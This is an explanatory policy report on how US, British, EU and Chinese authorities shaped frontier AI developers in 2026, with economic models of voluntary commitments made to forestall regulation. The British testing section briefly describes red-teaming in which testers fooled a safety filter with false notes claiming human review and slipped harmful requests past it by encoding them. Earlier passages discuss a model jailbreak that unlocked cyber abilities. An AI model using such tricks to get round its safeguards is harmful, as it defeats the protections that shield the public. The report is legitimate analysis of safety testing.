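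Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a method that unlocked its cyber abilities in general. Anthropic argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to every jailbreak, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases.

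The two sides agreed that a jailbreak existed but disagreed about how dangerous it was, and the technical evidence that would settle this is not public. It is doubtful that the jailbreak was the whole reason for the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government hardened its own national security systems, a condition Anthropic could not meet by fixing the model. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. None of this shows that the danger was invented, and Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had little reason to exaggerate it.

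Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. His letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter covered more than 100 companies and agencies. All were American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted, although the June ban had also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries. Lutnick kept the power to change the list and restore the licence requirement, according to The State of AI, a small news site.

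Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a second letter, dated 30 June, said exports of either model no longer needed a licence. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter from Lutnick that DW describes. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that it would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to another Claude model, Opus 4.8. The dispute therefore led to a more limited service even for users who had never tried to attack anything.

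### GPT-5.6 and the list of approved customers

OpenAI began its restricted preview of GPT-5.6 on the day of Lutnick's first letter. According to the Center for American Progress, Altman publicly called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. But he also said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. The administration gave its go-ahead on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day.

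The White House official's denial that any permission was required or granted is hard to reconcile with the records the government later listed in court. Bot Mutiny's summary describes 28 of them as messages that gave AI labs the names of trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the National Cyber Director's office.

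The first of these messages dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview, and the last from 17 September. By then GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for ten weeks, so officials must have cleared customers for at least one other model. The official's denial may still be accurate about public releases, but it leaves out the government's approval of who could use a model early, which is all the messages concern.

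### The unpublished framework

The June order called for a framework, which the administration finished on time but did not publish. The seven-page document is dated 31 July. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August and that uninvited companies did not learn what it contained. An unnamed White House official said that just because a document was unclassified did not mean it should be "broadcast" to everyone.

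Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from Axios, whose sources had been briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy summarised the published reports in its court filing. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have advanced capabilities that could endanger national security. It apparently does not define either condition clearly. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release.

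During the 30-day review, the developer would hold the model in a secure environment, record every use and restrict its own employees' access. The limit on employee access goes beyond anything in the published order. It could hinder the developer, because a company normally uses the last weeks before a launch to test and improve its model. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model, with no single office in charge.

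Several senators wrote to the administration to ask about the framework. A coalition from the left and right called for its publication, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four federal bodies on 7 August. On 1 September it sued them over what its complaint called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it.

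Protect Democracy told the court that the matter was urgent partly because California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Lawmakers can't copy a definition or test they haven't seen, and the companies knew more about the federal standards than the lawmakers did.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages). It said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited exemptions for cybersecurity information, commercial secrets and the government's internal advice.

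Some of these grounds are stronger than others. A list of a company's customers is plausibly confidential. The case for treating the framework itself as a national security secret is less clear, because an official described it as unclassified in August, though the government may have classified some of it since. A document that officials have discussed with the companies it concerns also doesn't look much like internal advice.

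The government answered the request for the legal authority with only one record, the draft executive order of 24 May. This suggests that officials had no separate legal opinion on file for clearing customers, but it proves little about the programme's legality, because a truly voluntary programme may need no special authority. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, and the framework was still secret.

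### Does the review amount to licensing?

A licensing system normally has a published standard, a way to apply, a decision, and a penalty for going ahead without a license. The American arrangements of 2026 have some of these features.

| Mark of a licence | How far it was present in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Known standard | Absent: the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished |
| Application | Partly present: companies submit models and customer lists, though no law tells them to |
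| Decision | Present for early customers; the White House denies it for general release |
| Penalty for going ahead | None in the order, but Anthropic lost access to two models after refusing a request |

The biggest difference from a real licence is that there is no standard for approval, which puts companies in a worse position. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody knew what a developer had to do to win approval. He thought even the administration did not know which safeguards it would accept for a model as capable as Mythos. An applicant for an ordinary licence can prepare to meet the standard and appeal if an official ignores it. OpenAI could do neither in June, when the framework did not yet exist.

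The evidence on penalties comes from one case. Anthropic had refused an official request before it was subjected to the export order, and other developers could see that. But Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, so its rivals might have concluded that they did not face the same risk. Whether the review is voluntary depends on what would happen if a developer on good terms with the administration launched a covered model against the administration's wishes, and there is no public example of that.

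The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together created a licensing regime, though it acknowledges that no single step did. This fairly describes how closed models with strong cyber abilities were treated, and how their first customers were chosen, between late June and mid-September. It does not fit open models, which the framework reportedly does not cover, or models below the threshold. The GPT-5.6 episode and the export order support the claim for the general release of covered models, but two cases in one month are too few to establish a settled practice.

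### The case for early access and the case against

There is a good security argument for early access. If a model can find thousands of unknown flaws, the government and the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids need time to repair their systems before criminals can use the same model. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that this benefit outweighed the drawbacks. Even a short head start helps, because attackers can no longer use a flaw that a defender has repaired.

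This argument supports a delay of some weeks, but it does not by itself support letting officials decide whether a model may be released at all. It applies weakly to the order against Anthropic, because that order withdrew a model the public already had. Excluding open models also leaves a gap, because an open model with abilities like those of Mythos would reach attackers and defenders on the same day, and officials could not recall it.

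Frazier and Rozenshtein also describe the drawbacks. Companies that take part launch later than those that do not. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, making it doubtful that CAISI could review them all in time. Officials who help choose trusted partners can also favour some businesses over others, leaving the rest less prepared for an attack.

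Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, is more worried about deliberate abuse. He imagines an administration secretly giving a new model to its own party's national committee before an election, but not to the other party's, though he reports no such case. He still accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

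Smaller developers have a different complaint. Stan describes the secret framework as an advantage for the large companies that have read it, and reports that officials left most open-source developers out of the August preview. That exclusion matters less because of the exemption for open models, since a developer that publishes its weights apparently does not face the review. A small company with a closed model is worse off, because it might cross a threshold it can't see and is less likely to get a meeting where someone would explain the rules.

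This fits Heath's prediction in Just Security that official control over access would reward insiders. The system may give large developers an advantage over small ones, but they may still dislike its uncertainty, which would explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both criticised parts of it.

America's allies also have reason to object. Conner wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June. If the framework does restrict such sharing, a measure meant to improve security would exclude some of the most experienced outside testers.

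When the White House cancelled the May ceremony, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that a government without an agreed process would eventually respond to a dangerous model hastily and excessively. The export order came three weeks later. Trump had signed the revised order by then, but officials needed another seven weeks to finish the framework, so the episode does not show whether an agreed process prevents such responses. The reviews since August would be better evidence, but the government is withholding the records of them.

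## How do Britain, the European Union and China influence AI developers?

American officials built their review of new models from requests and powers meant for other purposes. Britain also tests models by agreement, and its government has promised a law on powerful AI since 2024 but has not passed one. The European Union passed the AI Act, then offered companies a voluntary code that explains how to comply with part of it. China has binding rules on what chatbots may tell the public, and its officials privately guide companies on much else, including which chips to buy.

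| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials ask for | Access to models before release | A signature on a code about transparency, copyright and safety | By law, registration and control of content; informally, domestic chips and care over foreign travel |
| What they can threaten | A future law | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Refusal to register a product, and many other state powers |
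| What companies have changed | Safeguards that testers managed to break | Safety documents, most of them confidential | Models' answers and, reportedly, chip orders |
| When law came | Not yet | Before the code | Alongside the guidance |

### Britain: testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more than 100 technical specialists. It can't order a company to hand over a model, so it relies on developers agreeing to give its staff access, often before release. The staff test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyber attack or make a biological weapon, and they try to break its safeguards. They report their findings to the developer, which decides what to do.

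The arrangement has never been fully reliable. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 a committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access despite promising it at the Bletchley summit. The government also has little to threaten developers with, because most of the leading ones are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.

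The tests have still changed some products. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and retraining its filters. Anthropic reported the same month that British and American testers had fooled an early filter with false notes saying a human had reviewed the content. They also got harmful requests past the filter by encoding them, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack. These accounts come from the companies, which had little reason to publicise findings they ignored. Neither company said a British test had made it delay or cancel a release.

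In September 2026 the White House interrupted the arrangement by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to a Politico report cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the White House's request may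 not explain all of the company's conduct.

The Trump administration reversed its request within about two weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had worked with the labs and Washington to "retain access". He said the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

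Britain's access to models therefore depends on the American government as well as on the companies. A British statute would only partly solve this problem. It could penalise a developer for withholding a model, but if the White House opposed sharing it, the developer would have to defy one of the two governments.

### Britain's delayed bill

The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. In early 2025 it agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI needed its own legislation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government promised to consult on binding rules "shortly" and to give the institute a statutory basis.

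The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing unnamed Labour sources, that British ministers had held back the AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. Later that year they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed legislation further. By September 2026 the government was describing a different approach. Lord Wood, answering for the government in Goldsmith and Wood (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*, said that existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go.

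On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control over AI systems, and warned that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine while staying out of the hands of bad actors.

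Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. When questioned about an AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree on common principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might need to introduce some safeguards sooner. If the bill waits for that agreement, Parliament will not see it until more than three years after Labour promised it.

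It may have to wait longer than that. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) points out that the plan needs both the United States and China. China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July.

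Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds has given a more direct reason for not legislating. He told the BBC in December that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also rejected compulsory outside testing before release. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying the matter was "not as easy" as passing a law.

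The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, blames regulation for these delays. But Britain has no law on frontier AI, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection law or the order in which companies enter markets. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better guide to the effect of the EU's additional rules, of which the AI Act is only one.

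Britain may gain some of the missing powers through a different law. On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help officials learn how AI cyber incidents happen, and detailed rules and a consultation will follow. Smith, who opposes the amendment, thinks it goes much further. A developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, and ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions, wherever it was based.

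MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought the amendment left gaps in Britain's framework. Their November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten, including that there is no statutory power to obtain models and no power at all to stop a release. Burnham accepted that the cyber bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI. Parliament had still not passed the bill at the end of November.

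### Did voluntary access delay the British bill?

The order of events suggests that voluntary testing was not the main cause of the bill's delay, though it could have contributed by persuading ministers that somebody was already dealing with the problem. The institute was already testing models when Labour promised the law in 2024, and ministers at the time wanted the law to make existing agreements binding. The reported delay followed Donald Trump's return to office. In public, ministers now mostly cite Britain's dependence on foreign models and the limits of what one country can do.

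An exchange in the House of Commons on 20 May 2026 also fits this reading. An MP asked whether voluntary commitments through the institute were enough. According to Westminster Brief, the minister began by citing existing rules that apply where AI is used and new powers over chatbots, rather than by defending the commitments.

Access to developers' latest models probably made it easier for ministers to wait before legislating. It let Narayan tell Parliament that government scientists were examining those models, and a law that angered developers might have put that access at risk. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that turning the testing institute into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The think tank still wanted a narrow bill on frontier AI that built on developers' voluntary commitments.

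MPs on the business committee argue for a statutory power because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or the disclosure of incidents. On this evidence, voluntary access was at most a minor cause of the delay in legislating, well behind the wish to keep American models and good relations with Washington. Internal government papers could change that judgment, but they are not public.

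### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Since 2 August 2025 it has required companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Companies that make the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

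The Act states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides the detail. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. It calls for a developer to write a safety framework, much like those companies had promised in Seoul, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market.

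About two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list.

A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it complies. A signatory can point to the code, although signing does not guarantee that the Commission will find it compliant. The Commission has said that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and it may ask other companies for more information. It may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, and it promised to be lenient in the first year towards signatories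 that had not yet put everything in place. For xAI, these advantages cover only the safety duties.

EU officials also tried persuasion before the AI Act's duties applied. In September 2024, more than 100 companies signed the EU's AI Pact, pledging to start preparing for the Act early. Meta and Apple did not sign. Binding rules were already scheduled to follow these pledges, which was not true of the White House commitments of 2023.

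It is hard to tell what the code has changed inside companies. They send their reports on individual models to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only in some circumstances. Several signatories already had safety frameworks in 2024, so having one proves little about the code's effect. The most visible change is that companies now send these frameworks, which they once wrote for themselves, to an authority that has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

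Legal duties can also be delayed. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026 the EU finalised an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. High-risk systems include some that employers use to choose staff. Unlike Britain's delay, the EU's required legislators to vote for it and set new dates.

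Foreign governments can also pressure the EU. The Global Network Initiative notes that the Trump administration made trade threats over the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and that these threats may affect how American companies comply. A similar threat over the AI Act could weaken its enforcement even if no company openly refused to comply.

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the supplier is public or private. A system sold to both soldiers and civilians must still meet the rules for its civilian uses. European defence ministries must therefore settle military uses through contracts and national rules. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its services access to Mistral's models. The Act would not help Mistral refuse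 a military use, and no EU code sets out what a military AI contract should contain.

### China: registration and private guidance

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

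A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires developers to test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The standard was not itself binding, but companies followed it to get registered. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also questioned the models directly, often on politically sensitive topics, and that companies had to adjust and resubmit models that failed. The resulting changes in how Chinese models answer are the best-documented effect of state influence in the country. Registration works much like a licence, although the published rules are mainly about content and do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

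The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes China's wider approach as "state steering". Officials can influence companies by buying their services, allocating computing power, setting standards and reviewing their data security, so they have less need to seize a company. According to the article, this control has a limit, because a lab that loses its best researchers or answers mainly to officials could fall behind its rivals.

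Some of the Chinese state's shareholdings in AI developers are publicly recorded. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance makes the chatbot Doubao, but the subsidiary was known for holding licences for video and news services, and there is no public evidence that the state's director has influenced an AI model. In 2025 another developer, Zhipu, announced investments from funds owned by several Chinese cities. City governments may invest in a local company to attract jobs, so such a stake is weak evidence of control.

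The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return, although no published rule required this.

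The evidence that the Chinese government influences which chips companies buy is mixed. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Press reports based on unnamed sources said that officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20 and had later told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering another Nvidia chip. In November Nvidia said that large H20 orders had not materialised and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The lack of large orders is consistent with the reports, but Chinese companies may also have preferred other chips.

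Such guidance may slow a developer down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, again citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The report said that the training failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. If this is accurate, it supports the Cairo Review's view that officials can obtain obedience more easily than a leading model.

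In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with official backing. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open. The text is public, but there is little evidence that the companies have complied, and the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments missed their deadline. A general AI law was in the Chinese government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Like Britain, China has promises on severe risks but no general AI law, although it has strict rules about content.

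Researchers at Georgetown University examined nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese military contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many private companies and civilian universities among the suppliers. In January 2025 the US government restricted exports to Zhipu on the grounds that the company helped to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. The Cairo Review states that there is no evidence of deep involvement by Chinese AI labs in the country's military industry, but this is probably too strong for Chinese AI companies in general.

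The evidence that DeepSeek willingly assists China's military is weaker. The claim comes from an American official who spoke to Reuters anonymously in 2025. Chinese military tenders and a state arms maker have mentioned DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download those models without the company's help. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused a military use, as Anthropic did, but outsiders cannot tell whether any objected privately.

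### What does legal backing add?

Legal backing seems to matter most when a company refuses to cooperate. Meta rejected the EU's code and still has duties under the AI Act, whereas Anthropic could withhold a model from British testers without breaking any law. Legal duties also make it harder for another government to interfere quietly. The White House interrupted British testing with a request to two companies, but it could not release them from European law that way. It would have to persuade the EU to change the law or enforce it less strictly.

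Officials still influence companies informally after a law is passed, and in China and the EU the law gives their requests more weight. In China, the regulator that registers AI products is also, according to press reports, one of the bodies that tell companies which chips to avoid, and a company that needs its approval has good reason to comply. The EU's code is voluntary, but companies sign it partly because the Commission can fine them.

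Three cases are too few to show how much the law explains why companies comply in one place and hesitate in another. The EU has about 450 million people and is a market that developers are reluctant to lose, while Britain has about 70 million. China's leading developers need their own government's goodwill, whereas most of the developers that Britain and the EU want to influence are American. Any of these differences could be the reason instead. A government with a large market may also find it easier to pass a strict law, so the law may be a result of its influence as well as a source of it.

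The outcomes are not comparable either. British testers look for weaknesses in safeguards, the European AI Office receives confidential reports, and Chinese officials check political content, so no single measure shows which government has changed companies most. Researchers would learn more from comparisons within one jurisdiction, such as between Meta's safety practices and those of signatories that face the same European duties. If Parliament passes the cyber bill with a power to require tests, they could also compare British testers' access to models before and after the law takes effect.

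## What does economic theory predict when firms act to avoid a law?

Firms forestall a law they expect by acting voluntarily to make it less likely or less strict. Economists usually call this preemption, which is different from federal preemption of state laws. They have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in environmental policy, where companies cut pollution that no law yet limited. In their models, forestalling can help or harm society, depending largely on how likely the law was and who agreed to give it up.

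### A simple model

Suppose a law would cost a firm C and has a probability p of passing. If the firm does nothing, its expected cost is pC. It can instead offer a voluntary measure that costs c. If legislators accept the measure, they stop pushing for the law. The firm therefore offers the measure when c is less than pC.

Society's gain also depends on how much harm each option prevents. If the law prevents harm worth B and the measure prevents harm worth b, society gains from the exchange when b − c is greater than p(B − C). The firm ignores both b and B, so a measure can benefit the firm but leave everyone else worse off.

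The numbers below are invented. The law costs the firm 100 and prevents harm worth 150, so society gains 50 if it passes.

| | Law is likely | Law is unlikely | Measure makes the law likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the law without the measure | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of the law with the measure | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Cost of the measure | 50 | 18 | 18 |
| Harm the measure prevents | 70 | 40 | 40 |
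| Firm's expected cost without the measure | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Firm's expected cost with the measure | 50 | 18 | 50.8 |
| Society's expected gain without the measure | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Society's expected gain with the measure | 20 | 22 | 33.2 |

When the law is likely, the firm saves 10 and society loses 10, because society gives up a good chance of a strong law in return for a weak measure. Society would gain only if the measure prevented harm worth more than 80. When the law is unlikely, the firm offers an even weaker measure, but society still gains because it gives up so little.

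The value of a voluntary commitment depends both on its content and on how likely a law was without it. The White House commitments of 2023 look useful if Congress was never going to pass an AI law, but much worse if they displaced a law that had a 60% chance of passing.

In the last column, the measure doubles the chance of a law to 40%, and the law replaces the measure if it passes. Society gains 50 if the law passes and keeps the measure's 22 if it doesn't, which averages 33.2. The firm pays 100 if the law passes and 18 if it doesn't, which averages 50.8, compared with 20 if it had done nothing. A firm that foresees this will refuse the measure unless it gains at least 30.8 elsewhere.

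Society does best when a voluntary measure leads to a law, but that is also when a firm has most reason to refuse the measure. This is a problem for the claim that informal influence helps bring about regulation. If AI developers expected testing agreements to lead to costly rules, some would presumably decline to be tested. Those that cooperate may not expect such rules, or may expect to benefit from them.

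### Why a firm might want a law

A firm can benefit from a law that costs its rivals more. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon gives the example of DuPont, the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), coolants that damage the ozone layer. DuPont's patents had expired and its profit margins on CFCs were fairly low. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty of 1987, called for CFC production to fall by half by 1999. After new scientific evidence appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999. By June 1990 governments had amended the treaty to end all production by 2000. DuPont gained more than any other company because it had a large lead in making substitutes.

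Lyon argues that DuPont's promise signaled to regulators that replacing CFCs would cost less than they had thought, and that this signal was more believable than lobbying because DuPont was bearing the cost itself. He thinks the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition, but he warns that a regulator who mainly wants to help a domestic company could use the same kind of signal to justify rules that do little except burden that company's competitors. Just Security's suspicion about OpenAI's support for mandatory evaluations is a version of this concern.

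Governments can also give firms a stake in a future law. President George W. Bush's administration promised that companies that cut greenhouse gases early would receive credit if mandatory limits followed. Lyon points out that the credits were worthless without a law, so companies that expected to earn them had a reason to support one. If a government promised AI developers that a voluntary audit would count towards a later legal requirement, it would similarly reduce what they lose if their voluntary commitments lead to a law.

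A developer might even want a law that gives it no advantage over anyone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies, one that builds a general AI model and one that adapts it for a particular use. Both would be better off if each invested slightly more in safety, but neither will do so unless a rule binds the other. A legal minimum just above what they would otherwise choose solves this problem. The simple model omits this benefit because it treats a law only as a cost. The paper also finds that weak rules can backfire, so a developer could reasonably support one bill and oppose a milder one.

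### Who agrees to give up the law?

The simple model assumes that a voluntary measure ends the push for a law, but it doesn't explain why anyone would accept a weaker substitute. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain this by the effort that political action takes. In their model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether organising is worth the effort, which includes learning about the problem and agreeing on a strategy. If they organise, they and the firms lobby the government, which sets a mandatory level; otherwise, the voluntary level stands.

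Firms can exploit the cost of organising. In the invented example with a likely law, citizens can expect the law to prevent harm worth 90, which is 60% of 150. They will accept the measure, which prevents 70 for certain, only if a campaign for the law would cost them at least 20. At that cost, society's expected gain from pursuing the law falls from 30 to at most 10, so the measure is better after all, with a gain of 20.

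Maxwell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If citizens choose not to lobby for a law, both they and the firms are better off than if the firms had done nothing and the two sides had lobbied over one. The proof assumes that one group's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works, and that citizens make the choice themselves and know what they are getting.

The loss of 10 in the example must therefore have a different cause. Legislators can drop a bill that citizens would have campaigned for, or citizens can overestimate a measure. Both are plausible for AI, because outsiders can't check many of the promises companies have made. If citizens believe a measure prevents 70 and the firm delivers only half of that, they may give up a law they would have preferred.

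A bargain that leaves both firms and citizens better off can still fall well short of what is best for society. Each citizen who lobbies bears the full cost of doing so but receives only a small part of the benefit, so citizens lobby too little and can expect a weaker law than the best one. To avoid that law, firms only have to offer citizens as much as it would give them, minus what citizens would spend campaigning for it.

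The model also implies that subsidising citizens' groups can either encourage voluntary cuts or end them, depending on how expensive organising was to begin with. When organising is very expensive, firms do nothing, because nobody threatens them. As the cost falls, they make more voluntary cuts, but if it falls too far, forestalling the law may become so expensive that they stop making cuts and fight the law instead.

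*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) found that a law's chance of passing has an uneven effect on firms' efforts to avoid it. In the simple model, a firm will always pay more to avoid a law that is more likely to pass. But campaigners also demand more when they expect to win, so satisfying them becomes more expensive.

In an example worked from the paper's formulas, a campaign costs a tenth of what the law is worth to the campaigners. If the law has less than a 10% chance of passing, they never start, and the firm does nothing. Between 10% and about 17%, a small voluntary measure is enough to satisfy them, and the firm adopts it. From there to about 75%, satisfying them would cost the firm more than risking the law, so it does nothing. Above 75%, the law is so likely that the firm prefers to act voluntarily. A government that raises the chance of a law from 15%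 to 50% could therefore end voluntary action without getting the law passed.

Firms rarely know how much a campaign would cost their opponents. Lyon and Maxwell show that this uncertainty can lead a firm to take more voluntary action than it otherwise would, to guard against an unusually well-organised opponent. Voluntary action in an industry that faces no obvious threat of regulation therefore does not prove that the firms are acting out of conscience.

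Campaigners also adapt to what firms do. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad study boycotts and find that, where a regulator exists, a firm regulates itself to prevent public rules, while activists continue a boycott to make those rules more likely. A new promise by an AI company and a new campaign against it can both be responses to the same possible law.

### Negotiating with a regulator

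A government can also bargain with a firm directly. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli 1997) models a regulator and a firm negotiating how much pollution the firm will cut, knowing that a law may follow if they fail to agree. With a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. The agreement is generally stricter when the law is more likely, and if the law is likely enough, the agreed cut can be the best one for society, but this is not guaranteed.

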